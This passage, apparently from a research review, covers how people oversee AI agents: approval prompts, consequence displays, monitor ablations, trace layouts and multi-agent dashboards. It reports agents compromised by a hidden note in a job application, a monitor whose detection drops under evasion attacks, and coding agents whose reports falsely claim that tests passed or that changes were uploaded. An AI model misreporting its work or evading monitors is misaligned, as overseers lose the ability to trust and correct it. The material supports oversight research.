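Forbidden requests were also far more common in the study than they are likely to be at work. If only 20 requests in 1,000 were forbidden and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those who saw the short description would approve 11 of the forbidden requests and reject about 82 of the harmless ones. With the consequence display, they would approve about 5 and reject about 139. The consequence display would therefore prevent six more breaches but interrupt legitimate work 57 more times. That may be worthwhile to prevent leaks of financial records, but not to prevent minor mistakes. People might also read less carefully if they almost never saw a forbidden request.

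### Does organising the facts help?

The rate of unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the short description and the full log, then by another 8.3 points with the reorganised information in the consequence display. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that reorganisation lowered the rate by 7.9 points. The 95 percent credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 450 forbidden requests per display, nearly four times as many as in the study.

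The evidence that organisation saves time is slightly stronger. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the consequence display than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). But workload was almost the same, perhaps because people still had to read the evidence even if they no longer had to piece it together. Comprehension was about 5 points higher after adjustment, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

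People's confidence also seemed to match their performance better with the consequence display, but mostly because they made better decisions, not because they judged their own accuracy better. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. It was 0.210 with the short description and 0.143 with the consequence display. If everyone had stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.217 and 0.155, a gap almost as large.

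Hossain and colleagues also broke down the results by type of violation for the two fullest displays. The categories in this table overlap.

| Type of forbidden request | Approved with the full log | Approved with the consequence display |
|---|---|---|
| Local violation | 10 of 40 (25%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 (36%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| Any violation in a 12-step task | 20 of 60 (33%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
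| Violation that depends on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

The biggest difference was in the 12-step tasks, where a log takes the most work to piece together. The consequence display made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short when data passes through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. Still, people approved these requests no more often than other forbidden ones, so the result does not suggest that they were especially hard to catch. With only 30 cases per display, the lack of improvement could also be due to chance.

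Even if the consequence display clearly helped reviewers, the reason would be uncertain. The display puts the restriction first, states the combined effect just above the buttons and highlights the relevant steps, so it both reorders the facts and connects them. A simpler change, such as moving the restriction to the top of an ordinary log, might provide much of the same benefit.

### Which facts matter most?

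The experiment also can't show which of the added facts helped people most. The full log added the user's instructions and the agent's history together, so either could explain why reviewers did better with it than with the exact arguments alone. For a local violation, the restriction might have been enough. A fifth display, with the exact arguments and the restriction but no history, would have separated the two effects.

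Tests of the software behind the consequence display provide some indirect evidence. This software, called a monitor, records the agent's real actions instead of relying on the agent's account of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent makes a new file z′ from z₁ to zₖ, then:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A new file inherits all the sources of the files that went into it. This rule prevents the monitor from losing track of sensitive data, but it is not enough for the invoice task, because even a correct report of totals would have the raw rows among its sources. The monitor therefore has to check what the agent did with the rows, such as adding them up or copying them, against the user's restriction.

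Hossain and colleagues removed parts of the monitor and counted how many of 80 cumulative violations it still detected.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 (86%) |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 of 80 (38%) |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 (20%) |

Without the restriction, the monitor also raised false alarms in 15 of 120 harmless cases, compared with 5 for the complete version. It could still warn that an action involved sensitive data, but much legitimate work does too. People might use these facts differently, since they can guess what a user would want. But the results support the reasoning in the invoice case, where a reviewer needs both the restriction and the history.

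People may also approve actions that go beyond the task even when a prompt describes them clearly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts were in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 people who had to decide on every action still approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones (96 of 238), compared with 94 percent of the actions that the task required.

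Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32 percent. Twelve of the 34 also let the agent read private messages, which is harder to explain as something they welcomed. Yan classified the actions by whether the task authorised them, not by whether the person wanted them. More context can help a reviewer see that an action exceeds the task, but it won't make them reject an action they like.

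### When extra information hides a mistake

The clearest evidence that more information can hurt comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some people saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A more complex version of the model used six more features.

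In each experiment, people also judged a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced this flat because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms even though the flat had only one bedroom. Everyone saw the same details of the flat and the same inflated prediction, so the researchers could measure how seeing the formula affected people's corrections.

| Experiment | Participants | Main difference in design | Effect of seeing the formula on corrections |
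|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | A message pointed out the unusual flats to half of the participants | Smaller corrections without the message, no clear difference with it |

The published test statistics imply that seeing the formula moved people's estimates towards the inflated price by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. In the fourth, the effect was again about 0.35 for people who did not get the message. These effects are modest, but one might have expected the formula to move estimates away from the inflated price, because it showed exactly why the price was too high.

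Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overwhelmed people with detail and kept them from noticing the odd number of bathrooms. They also considered whether people had anchored on their guesses of the model's prediction. In the first two experiments, people had to make this guess before seeing the prediction, and it stayed on the screen. People who saw the simpler, two-feature formula guessed most accurately, so for a flat the model overpriced, they may have had a higher number in front of them when they gave their own estimate. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the harm remained, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation.

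Overload fits the effect of the message well, but besides directing attention, the message hinted that the model might be wrong, because it told people to take the unusual layout into account. Alternatively, people may have put more trust in a formula they could follow. The message also appeared only for flats the model had overpriced. A real warning system would sometimes interrupt people when nothing was wrong, and they might learn to ignore it.

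The third experiment suggests a different remedy, which is to have people judge the case before they see how the model works. This resembles the human-first order described earlier. Judging first may have encouraged people to look closely at the flat itself, although the experiment differed from the others in several ways.

Explaining an AI's answer also gives people more information without necessarily helping them find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that seeing an AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. When people then saw an explanation, their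 confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent. Judging from the published statistics, only about 27 people took part in this study, so it could have missed a small benefit.

These results are compatible with those of Hossain and colleagues because the added information was different. The formula and the explanations described how an AI reached its answer, whereas the log showed people what had happened to the file they were about to release. A long account of the agent's reasoning on an approval screen is probably more like the formula than the log.

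### When watching the agent narrows attention

A reviewer can also miss facts that are in plain view. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with websites containing dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. In eight others, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could stop the agent if they disagreed with it. The screen showed the agent's written plan next to its actions.

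Although the recording included the wider page, several participants looked only at what the agent selected. Four admitted they paid attention only to the product it chose and overlooked manipulative claims about other products. Two inspected only the browser tab that the agent had opened. One initially accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and said they would not have chosen that product because the bags might be smaller.

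Eight participants described switching back and forth between the plan and the actions, and they often missed quick changes. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Interpreting the agent took effort that they could have used to inspect the website.

Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 percent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. This is weak evidence that supervising makes people less aware in general, because each figure is based on about 176 judgements and a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. The interviews are more convincing because they describe what people overlooked and why.

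Despite their narrower attention, people supervising the agent avoided more of the manipulations, averaging 85 percent compared with 72 percent for people working alone. Tang and colleagues say that people supervising the agent were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks, but according to their figures, they did better in ten, the same in four and worse in two. Each condition had only about 11 people per task.

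The improvement may also come more from the agent than from the people supervising it. In earlier tests on the same tasks, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those five tasks, people supervising it avoided the manipulation only 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people working alone. The 54 percent rate suggests that a pause for approval often does not make people look for what is wrong.

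People seem especially unlikely to notice a problem when the agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application influenced the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6 percent of participants perceived an attack. Some experts did worse than other people because they focused on the agent's process and overlooked the content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. The researchers conclude that a useful warning has to interrupt the task and be easy to check.

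### Putting the relevant facts together

Context helps a reviewer catch violations only if it differs between forbidden and harmless actions. The times at which the agent opened the invoices would not depend on whether report.csv contained totals or raw rows, so showing those times would give the reviewer more to read without raising d'. The line about selecting raw rows does distinguish the two cases, but only for a reviewer who connects it with the restriction and the pending email.

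Long logs may be difficult to review because the reviewer has to connect several facts. Suppose a reviewer notices each fact 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The reviewer would then catch 80 percent of violations that depend on one fact, 64 percent of those that depend on two, and 51 percent of those that depend on three. A sentence that combines the facts could bring the rate back towards 80 percent. The flat with three bathrooms required a similar connection, because the formula was useful only to people who had noticed the unusual layout.

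For the invoice request, this suggests a screen that opens with the user's restriction and a few rows from report.csv, with the rest of the history available on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a statistical model's workings until a person asks for them and alerting people to unusual cases. They did not test hiding the workings. Hiding the history is also risky, because a reviewer who sees nothing wrong has little reason to open it.

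A shorter screen makes the reviewer more dependent on the software that selects the facts. In the user study, the sentence about consequences was always correct. In separate tests, the complete monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no verdict on six. It detected 95 percent of local violations but only 86 percent of cumulative ones, which are the cases where reviewers most need help. Under attacks designed to evade the monitor, detection of cumulative violations fell to 75 percent.

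The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with malicious content, blocking reduced the number of runs in which an agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one small language model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. If software can settle this many cases, reviewers could give more attention to the rest.

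Many cases may be unclear when the record is incomplete. With part of the record missing, the monitor detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unclear case reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed to 77 percent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In the invoice task, the prompt could list the contents of report.csv as unknown, and the reviewer would have to open the file before deciding.

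## How should the record of one agent's work be laid out?

A good record lets the reviewer compare the agent's result with the user's request and quickly find the evidence for each claim. In experiments, layouts designed this way have mostly saved people time. There is little evidence that they help people tell wrong results from right ones, and one layout seems to have made people more confident in results whose errors they had missed.

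*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that developers do little monitoring while a coding agent works and mostly review what it did afterwards. In the invoice task, a review afterwards is too late to stop the email, but the reviewer can still change the agent's settings before next month's invoices and ask the auditor to delete the raw rows.

### What people miss in a full trace

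*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the browser.

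In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. These figures measure the combined performance of the person and the agent, so a wrong result could mean that the person overlooked an error or that they noticed it but couldn't fix it.

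The aquarium task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items to the cart, but a log entry recorded three, and the participant believed it.

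Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Some had doubts but did not follow up on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Most of an agent's trace is of little use for checking its answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded web tasks in which agents took an average of 12 steps. Two researchers judged that only about three steps per task contained anything a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling and failed attempts.

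### Three shorter layouts

The second Microsoft study tested three ways to condense the trace:

- a flowchart, which showed the main actions as boxes in sequence
- a citation layout, which justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots
- a specification, which listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made

The researchers made all three by hand and left the full trace available. Participants saw a finished task and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right response. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

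| Layout | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

The specification did best, but this is weak evidence that its layout was the reason. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95 percent interval for its 26-point lead over the flowchart would run from about −2 to 54 points. Each layout also had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot than those in the flowchart's.

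Participants also spent over two minutes longer per task with the specification than with the other layouts, and went back to the full trace more often. Some found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order of events. On average, participants liked the full trace least but rated it best for checking an answer.

### More confidence, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. It also listed the agent's assumptions, and clicking on an item showed the relevant text and screenshot.

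Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. This time, the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. Hedges' g in the table is the difference between the two means, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
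|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface and 35 out of 48 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that people in this sample caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from two right answers that they rejected when they had the ordinary trace. The interval for overall accuracy is wide enough to include a large benefit or a moderate harm from the new interface.

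The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people's average confidence was 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This matters because a reviewer who feels unsure may look again or ask a colleague.

This finding needs to be replicated. It rests on only 11 missed errors per interface, the interval barely excludes zero, and the researchers compared several subsets of the data. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have evened out accuracy between the interfaces. People with less time might rely more on the layout.

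### Reasonable steps and green ticks

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because sensible steps can easily produce a wrong answer. In the aquarium task, the agent looked up prices, multiplied them by the number of visits and compared the totals. A flowchart of these steps would look much the same whether the youth price was real or estimated.

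Suppose, using invented figures, that the steps look reasonable in 95 percent of tasks with right results and 80 percent of tasks with wrong ones. A reviewer who starts out giving a result a 50 percent chance of being right should raise that to only 54 percent after seeing reasonable steps (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

A row of green ticks can mislead in the same way if the ticks repeat what the agent wrote. The researchers designed their interface to tick any requirement that the trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. Five such ticks all come from the same account, so they are not independent checks. In the invoice task, the requirement to send only totals could get a tick because a line in the trace describes report.csv as a "summary".

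A tick is also an AI verdict that the reviewer sees before the evidence, as in the AI-first order discussed earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, but they did not test the interface without the ticks. Other parts of the interface could also have reassured people. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

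### Graphs and live evidence

A graph may work better if it shows where data goes instead of only the order of the steps. Wu and colleagues tested such a graph with 20 regular users of AI agents. In half of the 46 sessions, participants saw only the chat with the agent and its output. In the other half, they could also open a graph in which each box showed a step's inputs and outputs, and the arrows showed how data passed between steps. Participants' judgments of whether the agent had completed the task were correct in 15 of the 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of the 23 without it.

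| Fault | Noticed without the graph | Noticed with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One of the required book lists was missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old reviews along with new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most with the articles, where the mistake appeared as two arrows leading to the wrong boxes. It helped least with the fictional place, where the steps were right and the mistake was in the content. This may be why the Microsoft flowchart did poorly, since reviewers can learn little from a sequence of actions about whether the agent carried out each one correctly.

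However, all the tasks that Wu and colleagues asked people to review contained an error, so we can't tell from the study whether the graph made people better at telling faulty work from sound work or just more suspicious. Opening the graph did not guarantee success. People succeeded in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they cross-checked several sources, but in only 4 of the 8 in which they looked at the graph and the output without cross-checking. Cross-checking may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may cross-check more and also do better for other reasons.

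HANSEL, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, gives the reviewer live copies of the web pages the agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant passages highlighted. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the reviewer can correct the search on the page. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with a standard display. Both displays included the full list of steps.

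When people got the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the standard display, and they reported less effort with HANSEL. When the agent's answer was wrong, people found the correct one themselves in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. When the agent was right, they answered correctly in 27 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 25 of 28 without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the study shows that HANSEL reduced time and effort but does not clearly show that it improved accuracy.

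HANSEL's software missed 14 percent of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and it sometimes presented the language model's own reasoning as if it were text from a page.

Other tools have made traces easier to understand. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people found some facts in an agent's trace about a minute faster with a new display. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that a visual trace helped people answer questions about what a coding agent had done and where it had gone wrong. But someone asked to locate an error already knows there is one, which a reviewer usually doesn't.

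### Activity and useful checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do before they accept faulty work. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining it. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

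Participants readily noticed the visible defects, as expected, since they could not move on until the checks passed. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39 percent). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12 across tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the silent defect.

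Other measures separated successes from failures more clearly. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They also rated their own checking as more thorough when they succeeded. Success rates were higher for advanced programmers (57 percent) than for beginners (17 percent), although each group had only six or seven people.

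Even a lot of checking can miss an error. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might miss this error, as might a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with the silent defects:

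| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| All silent defects | 71 |
| The person did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| They checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop-off came between the second and third stages, where people were active but did not check anything specific to the task. Some reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code. Once they had evidence that could reveal the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that an interface would achieve more by helping reviewers choose a useful check than by getting them to do more.

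Feedback may help them choose. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the study. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51 percent in the second half. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more defects. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. This result is tentative because the second group had only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty.

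In the invoice task, opening report.csv to confirm that it isn't empty is activity, whereas comparing its rows with the instruction to send only totals is a check, because it could reveal the breach.

### Who writes the summary?

Reviewers of coding agents often start by reading a summary the agent wrote. In the invoice task, the agent might write, "Reconciled the invoices and sent the summary report to the auditor." A reviewer who trusts that sentence has no reason to open the file.

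*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' stated plans and final reports with logs of what the agents did in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The logs covered 355,942 tool calls and were independent of the agents' accounts because the surrounding software recorded each call automatically. A language model split the plans and reports into separate steps and claims. Simple rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and the model did the matching where the rules failed.

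On average, a report referred to only 9.4 percent of the agent's actions, mostly because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7 percent of 59 actions.

The researchers also had a model use only the report to reconstruct the types of action in the log. They scored the result with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and accuracy, and found a mean of 0.20 and a median of 0.14. A short but accurate report can produce a low score. For example, a reconstruction that listed four of 59 actions and made no mistakes would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. Brevity was also a weak warning sign, since reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

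Some of the individual claims are a better reason for concern. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never ran a test. Another included the claim that the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no upload. A human coder judged 63 of 99 claims unsupported by the log, but this can't be read as an overall error rate because the sample contained only claims that the simple rules could not match, and the researchers had chosen them to cover a range of verdicts.

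The language model accepted 67 percent of the same 99 claims, compared with the human's 36 percent. Agreement between the two was so poor (a kappa of 0.185) that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. This is also a reason for caution about using a second model to award ticks.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift back towards plans that the agent has abandoned. They reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, and |P| is the length of the plan:

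divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

A positive drift means the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median drift was zero, but drift increased with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55). The researchers conclude that reports follow the agent's actions when it keeps to its plan and lean towards the plan when it doesn't.

Part of this pattern follows from the formulas for drift and divergence. If the agent carries out its plan exactly, the whole plan appears in order within the log. The report then can't share more with the plan than with the log, so drift can't be positive. The highest possible drift rises with divergence. This weakens the correlation as evidence that agents describe their plans instead of their actions.

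Smaller and indirect evidence also suggests that claims of success deserve the most attention. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record, though with so few reports the true rate could still be over 10 percent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 23 percent of the problems found between agents and developers, not 23 percent of the sessions. Checking the result does not settle whether the report is accurate, because a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

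### What to include in the record

The studies suggest several features that could make a record easier to check. The table shows how each might look in the invoice task and whether anyone has tested it on people who review finished work.

| Feature | In the invoice task | Tests with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and their status | "Send only totals: contradicted" | Tested as part of a larger redesign, which caught no additional errors |
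| Assumptions | "Used invoice dates, not payment dates" | Tested only together with requirements |
| Information the agent could not find | "No payment found for two invoices" | Tested only as part of other layouts |
| Links from claims to evidence | "Sent the summary report" opens the rows of report.csv | Live web pages saved time but did not clearly improve accuracy |
| The path of the data | An arrow from the raw rows to the email | People noticed more faults, but every test case had one |
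| Results that nobody verified | "Totals only: no check in the log" | Untested |
| A record made independently of the agent | File contents and tool calls, saved by other software | Not tested separately |

The record should make it easy to see what information the agent could not find. In the aquarium task, a line saying "youth price: not found, estimated" would have pointed to the error. One participant in the second Microsoft study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other layouts gave an impression of confidence. A record should also distinguish "not found" from "contradicted", because the first calls for more searching and the second for a correction.

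Listing the agent's assumptions is useful because each one suggests another way the agent could have done the task, though the displays of alternative runs do this more fully. Participants praised the assumptions, and in the second study two participants used them to find errors. But a short list may be misleading. Two participants in the third study worried that an overview with few or no assumptions had probably left some out.

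Each link needs to lead to evidence for the claim it accompanies. A claim that the agent edited a file can link to the edit, but a claim that all tests pass should link to the test run, not just the edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results when the log contains no action that verified them. This might also help reviewers choose a useful check, the step where most people failed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, who similarly suggest that interfaces could show which requirements the automatic checks have not tested.

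The summary, like the log, has to be produced independently of the agent. Most agent software already records tool calls automatically, but that helps little if reviewers first see the agent's own account, or checkmarks based on it. Hossain and colleagues built a consequence display that drew on a separate monitor, but they did not compare it with an agent's own summary.

Even an independent log can't confirm everything. It can show that an agent opened a web page, but not that the price on the page was current. It can show that the agent wrote report.csv, but unless the software also saved the file's contents, the reviewer won't learn that the file contains raw rows.

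## How should a dashboard show several agents at once?

A dashboard should lead the reviewer to the agent that most needs checking, then show what that agent proposes, why, and how uncertain the outcome is. It should also distinguish agents that have passed a check from those that have only reported no problem. The best evidence on what to show comes from studies of people directing simulated unmanned vehicles. Advice about which agent to show first is based more on reasoning than on experiments.

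Even a very clear record of one agent's work doesn't solve the problem of divided attention. While the reviewer reads one trace, the other agents either work unwatched or sit idle. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who ran three tasks at once often ended up with wrong results, but nobody ran one task at a time, so the study can't show how many of the errors came from dividing attention.

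### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers express the limit as fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in terms that also fit software agents:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Wood use this term in *Fan-out*, while Olsen and Goodrich use "interaction effort" because much of the work is mental and hard to time.

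Suppose each agent can work alone for nine minutes. A reviewer who handles each request in one minute has a fan-out of 1 + 9/1, or 10 agents. If a proper review takes three minutes, the fan-out falls to 1 + 9/3, or 4. A reviewer with ten agents would then need 30 minutes to review them all properly, so each agent would work for nine minutes, wait for 18 and be reviewed for three. The reviewer will be tempted to go back to one-minute reviews.

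A high fan-out can therefore be a bad sign. At the median speeds in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a reviewer working without a break could answer about 221 requests an hour with the short description of each action and 93 with the full log. If one request in 50 were for a forbidden action and reviewers made mistakes at the same rates as in the experiment, they would approve about 2.4 forbidden actions an hour with the description, four times the 0.6 they would approve with the log.

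Olsen and Goodrich want to reduce interaction effort without making the work worse, so they would not count this as an improvement. But whether anyone notices the difference depends on the measure of performance. In their example, a robot closes in on its target quickly while heading into a dead end. An agent that copies raw invoice rows into report.csv also seems to be making good progress.

The formula leaves out the time agents spend waiting for review. It works best if each agent needs attention just as the reviewer finishes with another, but real requests bunch together. For example, four agents might each work for nine minutes on average before needing a review, which takes three minutes on average. If both times are exponentially distributed, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about three minutes before each review, even though the reviewer is idle about a fifth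 of the time.

The fan-out formula also treats the length of an intervention as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows, and they suspect that regaining context after a switch limits fan-out more than anything else. If an intervention takes one minute plus 15 seconds for every agent under supervision, the fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 5. At five agents, each intervention takes 2.25 minutes, and 1 + 9/2.25 is 5.

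False alarms also take up the operator's time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the usual model leaves out false alarms and assumes that the operator moves from one robot to the next under ideal conditions.

### What, why and how certain

A dashboard can reduce the time needed to regain context by showing the right facts about each agent. Many experiments on this use situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the model's three levels. The examples in the table apply them to the invoice task.

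| Level | What the agent shows | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, status and proposed action | "Send report.csv to the auditor" |
| 2 | Its reasons | "The task ends with a report, and the auditor is an approved recipient" |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "The auditor will receive the file. Nobody has confirmed that it contains only totals" |

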